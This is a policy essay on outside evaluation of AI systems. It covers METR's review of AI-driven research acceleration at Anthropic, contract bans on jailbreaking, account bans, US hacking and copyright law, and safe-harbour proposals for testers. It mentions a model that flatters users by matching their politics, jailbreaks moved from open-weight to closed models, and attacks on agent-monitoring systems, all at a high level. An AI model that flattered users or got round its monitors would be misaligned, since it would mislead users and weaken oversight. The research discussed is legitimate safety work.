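The third point depends on the word "consistently". A lender's software makes the same kind of decision about similar people every month, so a long record of fair outcomes is a good guide to the next month. A chatbot's record is a weaker guide, because it receives inputs nobody anticipated and its developer keeps changing it. O'Neil's standard still makes sense for a chatbot, but an outsider can't show that one meets it.

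The most important difference is that O'Neil gets her data from companies that supply it or follow her instructions, or through regulators that compel companies to hand it over. Casper and colleagues would class such records as outside-the-box information, so O'Neil's black-box audits start with information that most outside evaluators lack. A campaign group that tests a chatbot by posing as teenagers relies on the made-up inputs that she says she avoids.

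Her argument is therefore a weak defence of ordinary outside testing, but a good case for giving outside evaluators data about real use. Evaluators offered either a model's weights or a random sample of 3,000 real conversations with teenagers should usually choose the conversations. If the sample contained no failures, it would put a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate in actual use, and evaluators wouldn't have to guess what teenagers type. Reading conversations also takes less specialised skill than analysing weights. Privacy is the main obstacle, and a serious one. Somebody would also still have to decide which answers count as harmful.

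Records can't reveal dangers that haven't yet occurred. A new product has no history, and perhaps nobody has yet asked it for help with a biological weapon. Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access, and they have the better argument when it comes to these dangers. An evaluator with access to the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input make a bad answer more likely, instead of trying thousands of wordings.

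White-box access can also give some evidence that a failure won't happen. Casper and colleagues discuss a model that may flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only try many conversations and look for flattery. An evaluator with white-box access can train a second program to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no such program could do better than chance, the model would have no information about the user's politics to act on. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and that nobody knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

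Outsiders can get part of this benefit without anyone's permission, because some developers publish their models' weights. Researchers have developed attacks on these models and then tried them on closed ones. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. If an attack succeeds, the closed model has the flaw, but a failed attack doesn't rule the flaw out, because a different attack might still work.

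Both sides have a stake in the dispute. O'Neil sells black-box audits, and many of Casper's co-authors study the insides of models for a living. Google took a position close to O'Neil's in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. A company that believed the claim could support it by letting outsiders freely audit its systems' inputs and outputs.

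### What outsiders cannot test at all

Nobody outside a company can send a prompt to a model that the company hasn't released. Developers use such models in their own work, sometimes as agents that write code and run experiments, so a model can do harm before the public has heard of it. Outside evaluators also can't see which training data the developer chose, whether it trained the model on published test questions, or what it did when an internal test went badly. Leaks may reveal some of this, but outsiders can't plan a study around them.

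Even official testers often depend on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

Most of what the public knows about these subjects comes from the companies or from cooperative evaluations. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has done several. According to METR's *Updates*, a member of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar problems at OpenAI. The companies use these monitors on agents working internally, so an evaluator without their permission could not have tested them.

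### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026 METR began an eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

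METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

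An outsider could have made a rougher estimate from released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone with only those models' scores could have argued that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He writes that adding the recent internal models made that argument untenable and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval, so the internal scores mattered more as evidence of a lasting acceleration than for their effect on the estimate.

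METR's access revealed more about Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. An estimate just below twice that rate therefore has very different consequences from one just above it.

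Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

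The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outside testers could not have discovered what the statement left out by prompting Claude, however many prompts they sent.

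METR had been critical despite having access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. It thought a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions.

Readers can't check the November assessment as they can an outside test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR was free to say that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measures, and details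 of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Outsiders can at least debate the figure of 1.9, because Anthropic left the benchmark index unredacted. They are much less able to assess the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted the reasons for that claim. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the full report either. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same documents could have reached a different conclusion.

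METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company can't cancel a study it never agreed to, but an evaluator working without Anthropic's permission couldn't have started this check.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

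Byrne (2026) replied the same day that those reasons applied to publishing the report, not to showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's distinction is sound, because other developers could not copy anything from a report that the committee kept secret. Sharing the report with the committee would also let readers whom neither METR nor Anthropic had chosen check METR's conclusions for the first time.

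## How contracts, account bans and laws restrict outside tests

Outside evaluators can test an AI system without the developer's invitation, but most need an account and have to accept its contract. Chatbot companies can see who is using an account and block them, so they have much more control than search engine companies over who tests their products.

### What the contracts forbid

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that the terms of the most popular systems prohibited much ordinary safety research, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed how they detected and punished violations. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection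 and Midjourney seemed to have a way to appeal.

Some of the seven promised legal protection to people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety.

OpenAI's usage policy has since become stricter. An older version, copied on the website WiredWhite, banned circumventing safeguards unless OpenAI supported the work or it was research that followed the company's publication rules. By October 2025 the ban had no exception for research, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) listed "unsolicited safety testing" among forbidden uses, alongside weapons development and gambling. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, keeps both bans. It permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only in a passage about training rival models,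 and OpenAI may grant exceptions to "specific partners" case by case.

OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing". Taken literally, the phrase covers nearly every outside test of a safety claim, including Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens. It could also mean using OpenAI's models to probe other companies' systems. Researchers cannot tell which meaning OpenAI will apply.

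OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users outside Europe, restricts most of the usual test methods as well.

| What a tester does | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Registers as an invented 13-year-old | Users must give accurate registration details |
| Runs a script that collects answers from the ChatGPT website | Users may not extract outputs automatically |
| Opens extra accounts to get around a message limit | Users may not circumvent rate limits |
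| Rewords a refused request until the chatbot complies | Users may not bypass safety mitigations |
| Puts a set of benchmark questions to a model | OpenAI allows evaluation and benchmarking |

Rate limits slow outside tests, which need many trials. If an account allows 100 messages a day, a test with 3,000 trials takes a month, and the company may update the product in the meantime. The API avoids this problem because it is meant for programs, but OpenAI's contract for API customers contains the same ban on bypassing safety mitigations.

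OpenAI may close an account if it decides that the user broke the rules or that the use could harm OpenAI or anyone else, though the user can appeal. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A university that lost a two-year study to a mistaken ban could therefore expect to recover little more than its subscription fees.

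Anthropic's consumer terms are broader in one respect, because they forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". An accurate report that embarrassed the company could count. Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 also banned jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) that the company had not authorised. Testers can't avoid the usage policy by switching to the API, because the current version, effective 12 November 2026, also covers API customers, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

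Google's December 2024 policy banned users from manipulating a model into breaking its rules, but Google said it might make exceptions for scientific work or where the public benefit outweighed the harm. xAI's January 2025 policy allowed only its official red team and others it had approved to circumvent safeguards. Meta's September 2024 policy for Llama 3.2 also prohibited circumventing safety measures, but Meta can't suspend someone running a downloaded model on their own computer. Researchers who can't risk losing access therefore have good reason to study models with published weights, even if fewer people use them.

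### Account closures and misuse filters

The best-documented account suspensions involve Midjourney, which makes an image generator. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen found that simple prompts made the generator produce near-copies of film scenes, and he published the results with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, write that Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. Each suspension cost him the price of a subscription, which soon added up to hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

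Midjourney also added penalties to its terms. It warned users who knowingly infringe copyright, and cost it money by doing so, that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A company has a fair reason to deter people from making pirated images, but researchers can't test for copying without producing some copies. Midjourney could have distinguished between selling such images and publishing a few as evidence. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ends if the user relies on the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

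Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research. They withhold the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the suspensions were reasonable. They add that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the paper, claims that AI companies often suspend "researchers who report flaws". The paper supports only the weaker claim that companies suspended some researchers while they were working, which an automatic filter could do without anyone at the company knowing that a report was coming.

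On 23 October 2026, OpenAI mistakenly closed the account of a security researcher known as @log4j for "cyber abuse", according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. The researcher, who had used OpenAI's tools to analyse the software in a Samsung television at home, lost about $500 in credit. An OpenAI researcher, roon, said publicly that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary was hard to draw, and that the company had never banned reverse engineering. OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

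@log4j was studying a television, not testing OpenAI's models, but the same filters apply to people who do test them. The case had caused an argument online before OpenAI reversed the ban, so a little-known student might have waited longer for a reversal.

Developers have a serious reason for using filters, because a tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will help build a bomb sends the same messages as someone who wants to build one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects users who may be planning violence. Being a researcher doesn't prove that someone's intentions are harmless. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* in Tom's Guide.

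Even an accurate filter flags many innocent users, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's million users are attackers, and its filter flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users. The filter should also flag about 99% of testers who imitate attackers, a much higher rate than for other innocent users.

For the most dangerous subjects, a company can reasonably block a user before investigating, provided that someone soon reads the appeal. This is much harder to justify for a test of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, because the test contains nothing an attacker could use.

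Companies can also ask for proof of identity. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring some API customers to provide a government-issued document before using certain models. This check makes it harder for attackers to return after a ban. The company also learns who its testers are and can more easily treat them differently from ordinary customers.

People who think a company banned them unfairly have limited legal remedies in the United States. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their contract by cancelling the site's Facebook account. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, the judges held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected Meta because it had acted as a publisher. A chatbot company might find that defence harder to use,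 because a private conversation with a chatbot is less like publishing other people's posts.

### Computer crime law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It allows prosecutors to charge people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have, and companies to sue them. Researchers long feared that the act covered anyone who broke a website's terms of service. If it did, someone who invented a job applicant to test a hiring website could go to prison.

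Christian Sandvig, one of the researchers who proposed posed-user tests of online platforms in 2014, challenged the act in court with several colleagues. They wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to look for discrimination. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that their plans would not break the act, because violating a public website's terms is not a crime under it. The ruling did not bind other courts.

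The Supreme Court narrowed the act the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted parts for an improper reason. It did not decide whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits or whether a contract can too.

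Under the reasoning in *Van Buren*, a customer who sends a forbidden prompt through a valid account has probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the customer was allowed to access the system. Someone who returns under another name after a ban takes a greater risk. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures, a company that gathered users' data from social networks, had broken the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. Southen's experience with Midjourney shows how a tester could end up returning after a ban without having planned to.

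In 2022 the Justice Department also announced that it should not charge people for good-faith security research, and that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not by itself enough to justify federal charges. The policy helps researchers who use such accounts to test for discrimination. Its protection for AI safety tests is less certain, because it defines the research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability". That clearly covers a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another user's messages, but perhaps not one that makes it encourage an eating disorder, even though that response is dangerous. The Justice Department can also withdraw the policy, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

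In 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss part of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, and alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products by using prompts to get copies of articles. The Times answered that it had only used the products to look for evidence. OpenAI made the accusation in its own defence and did not sue the newspaper under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Still, Longpre and colleagues cite it as a sign that the legal risk is real, because a developer could make the same accusation against a tester.

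As the CFAA has narrowed, contract law has become more important. In a 2026 case about an AI agent that used Amazon's website, the Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling on the act did not stop Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But contract claims can also fail. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use barring data* describes a 2024 case in which a federal court in California held that federal copyright law overrode contract claims against scraping. X Corp, the owner of X, had brought the claims against Bright Data, a company that collects public web pages. The ruling helps researchers who copy public posts more than those who write jailbreaks.

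### Copyright locks and illegal images

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, even if they don't intend to pirate anything. Security researchers obtained an exemption because the ban hindered their work. In 2023 a petitioner asked for a similar exemption for people who investigate bias in generative AI.

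The US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over accounts, which an exemption could not change. It also doubted that methods such as rewording prompts break a technical lock. If the Office is right about prompts, most testers never needed the exemption. A court could disagree, though, and researchers who use more technical methods have no exemption to protect them.

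Laws against child sexual abuse imagery are a much firmer barrier. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess such images, with no exception for testing an AI model. A person who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them has a defence against a possession charge. That may protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but not someone who sends a thousand prompts to measure how often a safeguard fails. Longpre and colleagues point out that a developer's promise not to sue doesn't help either, because a company can't waive criminal law.

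Legislators have good reasons to be strict about sexual images of children, because the images can harm real children whose photographs a model has altered, and an offender could easily claim to be a researcher. But the laws also stop outsiders from directly testing whether an image generator will make such images, which is one of the most serious failures it can have. Outsiders can check whether it makes sexual images of adults without consent, or study images that users have already posted, but neither method measures how often it makes sexual images of children.

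In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise selected testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations, to check whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. Requiring authorisation addresses the concern that offenders could pose as researchers. Journalists and small campaign groups would benefit only if the government authorised them.

### Lawsuits and other retaliation

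Some companies have responded to outside projects with bans, legal demands or lawsuits. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others behind New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected advertisements through volunteers' browsers. Facebook said the extension broke its ban on scraping and gathered data about people who had not agreed, whom it had to protect under a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The evidence on privacy favoured the researchers. They said the extension collected details of advertisers, not of private users, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and supported them. After the ban, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

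AlgorithmWatch stopped its study of Instagram that summer. It said that Facebook had accused it of breaking the terms of service and European data protection law, and had threatened "more formal engagement" if the dispute continued. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and decided it could not risk a legal fight with such a large company. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted to help the researchers continue in a way that protected privacy.

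Also in 2021, Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, subpoenaed campaigners who had helped expose its business. It demanded documents, including their correspondence with journalists. Clearview was defending a privacy lawsuit in Illinois, and American courts allow defendants to seek relevant evidence from outsiders. But a subpoena can leave a small organisation with legal bills and make its sources less willing to trust it.

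X Corp sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023 over a study of hate speech on X. CCDH had used automated tools to collect public posts, which X's terms prohibit, and X said it lost millions of dollars because the research drove advertisers away. A federal judge dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech.

X appealed, arguing in its 2024 reply to the appeals court that the judge had wrongly turned its "vanilla" contract claim for economic losses into a claim about reputation (MLex, *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case against Center for Countering Digital*, 2024). The digital rights group EFF (2024) and its allies argued that contract terms are void in California if they deter speech on matters of public interest. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has yet to decide it, according to *X Corp. v.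 Center for Countering Digital Hate* by the Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University that supports CCDH. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

X has a point that CCDH accepted rules against scraping and broke them. But the loss it wants compensation for came from advertisers' reactions to what CCDH published, not from the scraping. If the appeals court upholds the dismissal, AI developers will find it harder to recover damages for the effects of a critical report, though they will still be able to close the tester's account.

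X also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported in 2023 that large companies' advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. X said the group had manufactured the results by following extremists and big brands from one account and refreshing the page until the two appeared together. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how often ordinary users saw such pairings, but it doesn't refute the claim that X's system could produce them. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit allowed X to continue lawsuits in Ireland and Singapore because Media Matters had waited too long to object, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars fighting the company.

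Governments can also pressure evaluators. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans, including Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of leading efforts to make American platforms censor American opinions. The groups denied this and called the restrictions an attack on free speech. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The State Department objected to campaigns about online speech, not to tests of chatbots, but CCDH does both, and a foreign researcher there could reasonably worry that the government would not distinguish between them.

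### Evidence that research has been lost

Few cases of companies stopping research are documented, and most concern social media. AlgorithmWatch abandoned its Instagram project, and Facebook interrupted the work at New York University. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 and blamed the cost of its legal battles. Southen lost several accounts but still published the findings.

In a survey of 167 researchers by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which Reuters reported in November 2023, respondents described 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Most also feared that X might sue them. But X had ended free access to its data earlier that year, which probably explains much of the disruption. The survey is therefore good evidence that losing access stops research, but weaker evidence about the effect of lawsuits.

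For AI, the evidence consists mostly of researchers' reported fears. Longpre and co-authors describe informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers waited for others to go first, shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, or avoided trouble by choosing milder subjects, such as testing text instead of more provocative images. The paper gives no count of abandoned studies. Longpre and co-authors acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who were deterred by the risks from doing any safety research. This could make the problem look smaller than it is. But the participants were also campaigning for legal protection, which gave them a reason to emphasise their worries.

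Outside evaluation has continued despite the restrictions. Academic audits have become more common, and campaign groups have tested ChatGPT using fictional teenage personas in spite of OpenAI's rules. Nobody can count how many studies the restrictions have deterred.

Researchers' choice of models to study might reveal some of the effect of these restrictions. Longpre and colleagues found that most red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run without an account, and on models from OpenAI, which was often lax in enforcing its rules. Fear of losing access would explain this pattern, but so would convenience, since Llama was free to download and OpenAI had a popular product with an API. A survey asking a random sample of AI researchers which tests they had dropped, and why, would better separate the two explanations.

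## Safe harbours and legal rights of access

Auditors in many other industries have some way to get confidential information. Raji and colleagues found this in all 13 of the audit schemes they compared, which were mostly American and covered finance, health, food, the environment and other fields.

| What the auditor checks | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|---|
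| Listed companies' accounts | The company | Site visits, financial statements and governance records |
| Greenhouse gas reports in California | The company | Site visits, emissions and product data, interviews |
| Organic food | The company | Site visits |
| Clinical trials | A regulator | Site visits and patient records |
| Nursing homes | A regulator | Site visits, clinical records, surveys and interviews |

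None of these schemes helps a newspaper or campaign group that wants to evaluate a system without the company's invitation. Ten of the 13 are third-party audits. In six of those, the company chooses and pays a private auditor, and in the other four a regulator sends public officials. The comparison is therefore more useful for answering developers' worries about trade secrets than as a precedent for outside evaluation. Accountants and drug inspectors routinely see secrets, under rules about what they may do with them.

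Raji and colleagues want to extend such access to outsiders. They suggest that a professional body accredit public interest groups, law firms and journalists to audit AI. The body would withdraw accreditation from anyone who sold a company's information to a competitor or handled private data carelessly.

Auditors can sometimes examine a model without taking a copy of it. In the US government's face recognition tests, for example, companies run their models through a custom API. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports wide academic agreement that secure facilities can allow deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security. It also notes that companies have done much less of this than is possible.

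Access can still be inadequate if the company controls what the auditor sees. Raji and colleagues cite a study of audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. When Facebook agreed to share data with social scientists, it sent incomplete files late and without a clear guide to their contents.

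### How a safe harbour would work

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers voluntarily make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow published rules.

The rules of a safe harbour would resemble those that companies already set for people who look for security flaws. A researcher might have to report a serious problem to the company before publishing it, wait a set time, protect users' privacy and withhold the most dangerous details. The safe harbour would cover tests for traditional security flaws and for anything the company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and advice on self-harm.

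Researchers would not have to apply beforehand. If the company later objected to a test, the researcher would have to show, in court if necessary, that the test had followed the rules. Someone who used a jailbreak to blackmail the company could not show this, and the company could still sue them.

Longpre and colleagues say a company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher who had followed every rule could still lose protection for displeasing the company.

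A promise not to sue is little use to someone whose account the company has closed. The second promise, a technical safe harbour, is meant to prevent that. Longpre and colleagues sketch how it could work:

1. Before testing, the researcher files a form with a name, API key, institution, list of colleagues, research question and timetable. The form also lists the forbidden topics that the tests will involve.
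2. If the company's filters flag an account, the company looks for a matching form. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is a form, the company checks that the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, that the flagged messages fit the plan, and that the researcher has not broken the disclosure rules.
4. If the company is still worried, it can suspend the account, but it has to explain why to the institution or the person supervising the work.
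5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The company can ask the institution whether it stands by the work.

Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities, non-profits or government bodies decide which researchers get access. One candidate is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers. The AI company could trace each API key to the organisation that vouched for its user, which would be responsible for any misuse. An attacker would have to fool a university as well as the company, and a careless university could lose access for all its researchers. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

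This arrangement would solve much of the problem with misuse filters, but it has three weaknesses.

The company would learn in advance who was testing its product and what they were looking for, so it could more easily give testers special treatment. A university could reduce this risk by keeping the form sealed and confirming the researcher's status only after the company had flagged the account. This would also suit researchers who pose as teenagers on a consumer app, because a test from a labelled research account would reveal little about how the app treats a child.

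The requirement to belong to a recognised institution would exclude many journalists and unpaid individuals. Reid Southen, whose accounts Midjourney suspended, would have needed an organisation to vouch for the work.

Companies might also accept only friendly institutions as partners. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that the national research programme help choose the partners. But AI companies supply some of the programme's resources, so its independence could be in doubt.

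### What companies have promised so far

An open letter in March 2024 called for a safe harbour for outside evaluation. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI had extended its legal promise to academic safety research that January, but Longpre and colleagues found the new wording unclear about which activities it covered. Cohere's policy allowed deliberate attacks on its models if users reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack responsibly.

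In February 2025, Stanford HAI stated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Its brief relies on the same review as the original proposal, so it is weak evidence about what had changed since that proposal. Later evidence shows that OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", which is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect academic research.

The campaign has also tried to make it easier for companies to protect researchers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents legal wording that companies can copy and a standard form for reporting flaws. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to every company affected. At present, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five chatbots might tell only one developer.

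Disclosure rules borrowed from computer security do not suit every AI flaw. It makes sense for a researcher who finds a way to steal passwords to keep quiet until the company has fixed it. But if a chatbot flatters people who have delusions, there may be no quick fix, and its users would benefit from an early warning. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes this distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks that work on almost any request, but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A safe harbour that required months of silence about every flaw would protect researchers but delay warnings the public needs.

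The most detailed current promise comes from HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their systems. On 20 January 2026 it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a business that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a legal claim over authorised work.

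HackerOne's guide to its safe harbours is meant to prevent companies from being the sole judges of whether a researcher acted in good faith. If a company and a researcher disagree, they should look to common standards of good practice. The company also can't retroactively withdraw protection from work that qualified for it. The safe harbour statement covers probing a model's behaviour and bypassing its safeguards, which older promises on security research often left out.

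Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI framework, whereas its older safe harbour for security research is on by default in every new programme. Neither the launch announcement nor the guide names a company that has adopted the framework. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* contrasts the framework with the tighter control that OpenAI and Anthropic keep over outside research. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

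The promise also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If Snapchat adopted it for My AI, the promise would not bind OpenAI, whose technology My AI uses. "Limited exemptions" from the terms of service may not stop an automatic filter from closing an account, so the framework is closer to a legal safe harbour than a technical one.

Developers can protect testers without HackerOne or a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that they could publish permission to test on their own websites, provide a channel for reporting all kinds of harm and promise not to retaliate against critics.

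### Permission before the test

Many developers prefer to approve testers in advance. Anthropic runs a programme that pays people to find ways around its models' safeguards. Researchers must apply, wait for an invitation and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Anthropic's help page. OpenAI also selects outside testers by application, and CyberScoop reports that some may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

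A tester who gets permission in advance knows what the company allows before starting. The company can check the tester's identity, provide credits and perhaps offer a model without its usual filters. But it also learns about the test, can turn down a critic and can limit what the tester publishes. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that it helps to know someone at OpenAI, and say that some applicants never hear back.

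Protection after the fact leaves these choices to the tester. Suppose a reporter hears on Monday that a chatbot is giving voters the wrong date for Friday's election. Applying to a research programme would take too long, but a published safe harbour would let the reporter start testing that afternoon. The reporter could not be certain of protection, though, and might later have to prove that the test followed the rules.

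Whether a developer should vet tests in advance depends on how dangerous they are. A developer can reasonably insist on knowing who is asking about biological weapons, but it has little reason to vet harmless tests.

Security policies offer some protection to people the company has not invited, but often on terms the company sets. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic decides "at our sole discretion" whether a reported vulnerability exists. CyberScoop reports that researchers must also notify Anthropic before revealing a vulnerability, though Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

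### Data rights under the EU's Digital Services Act

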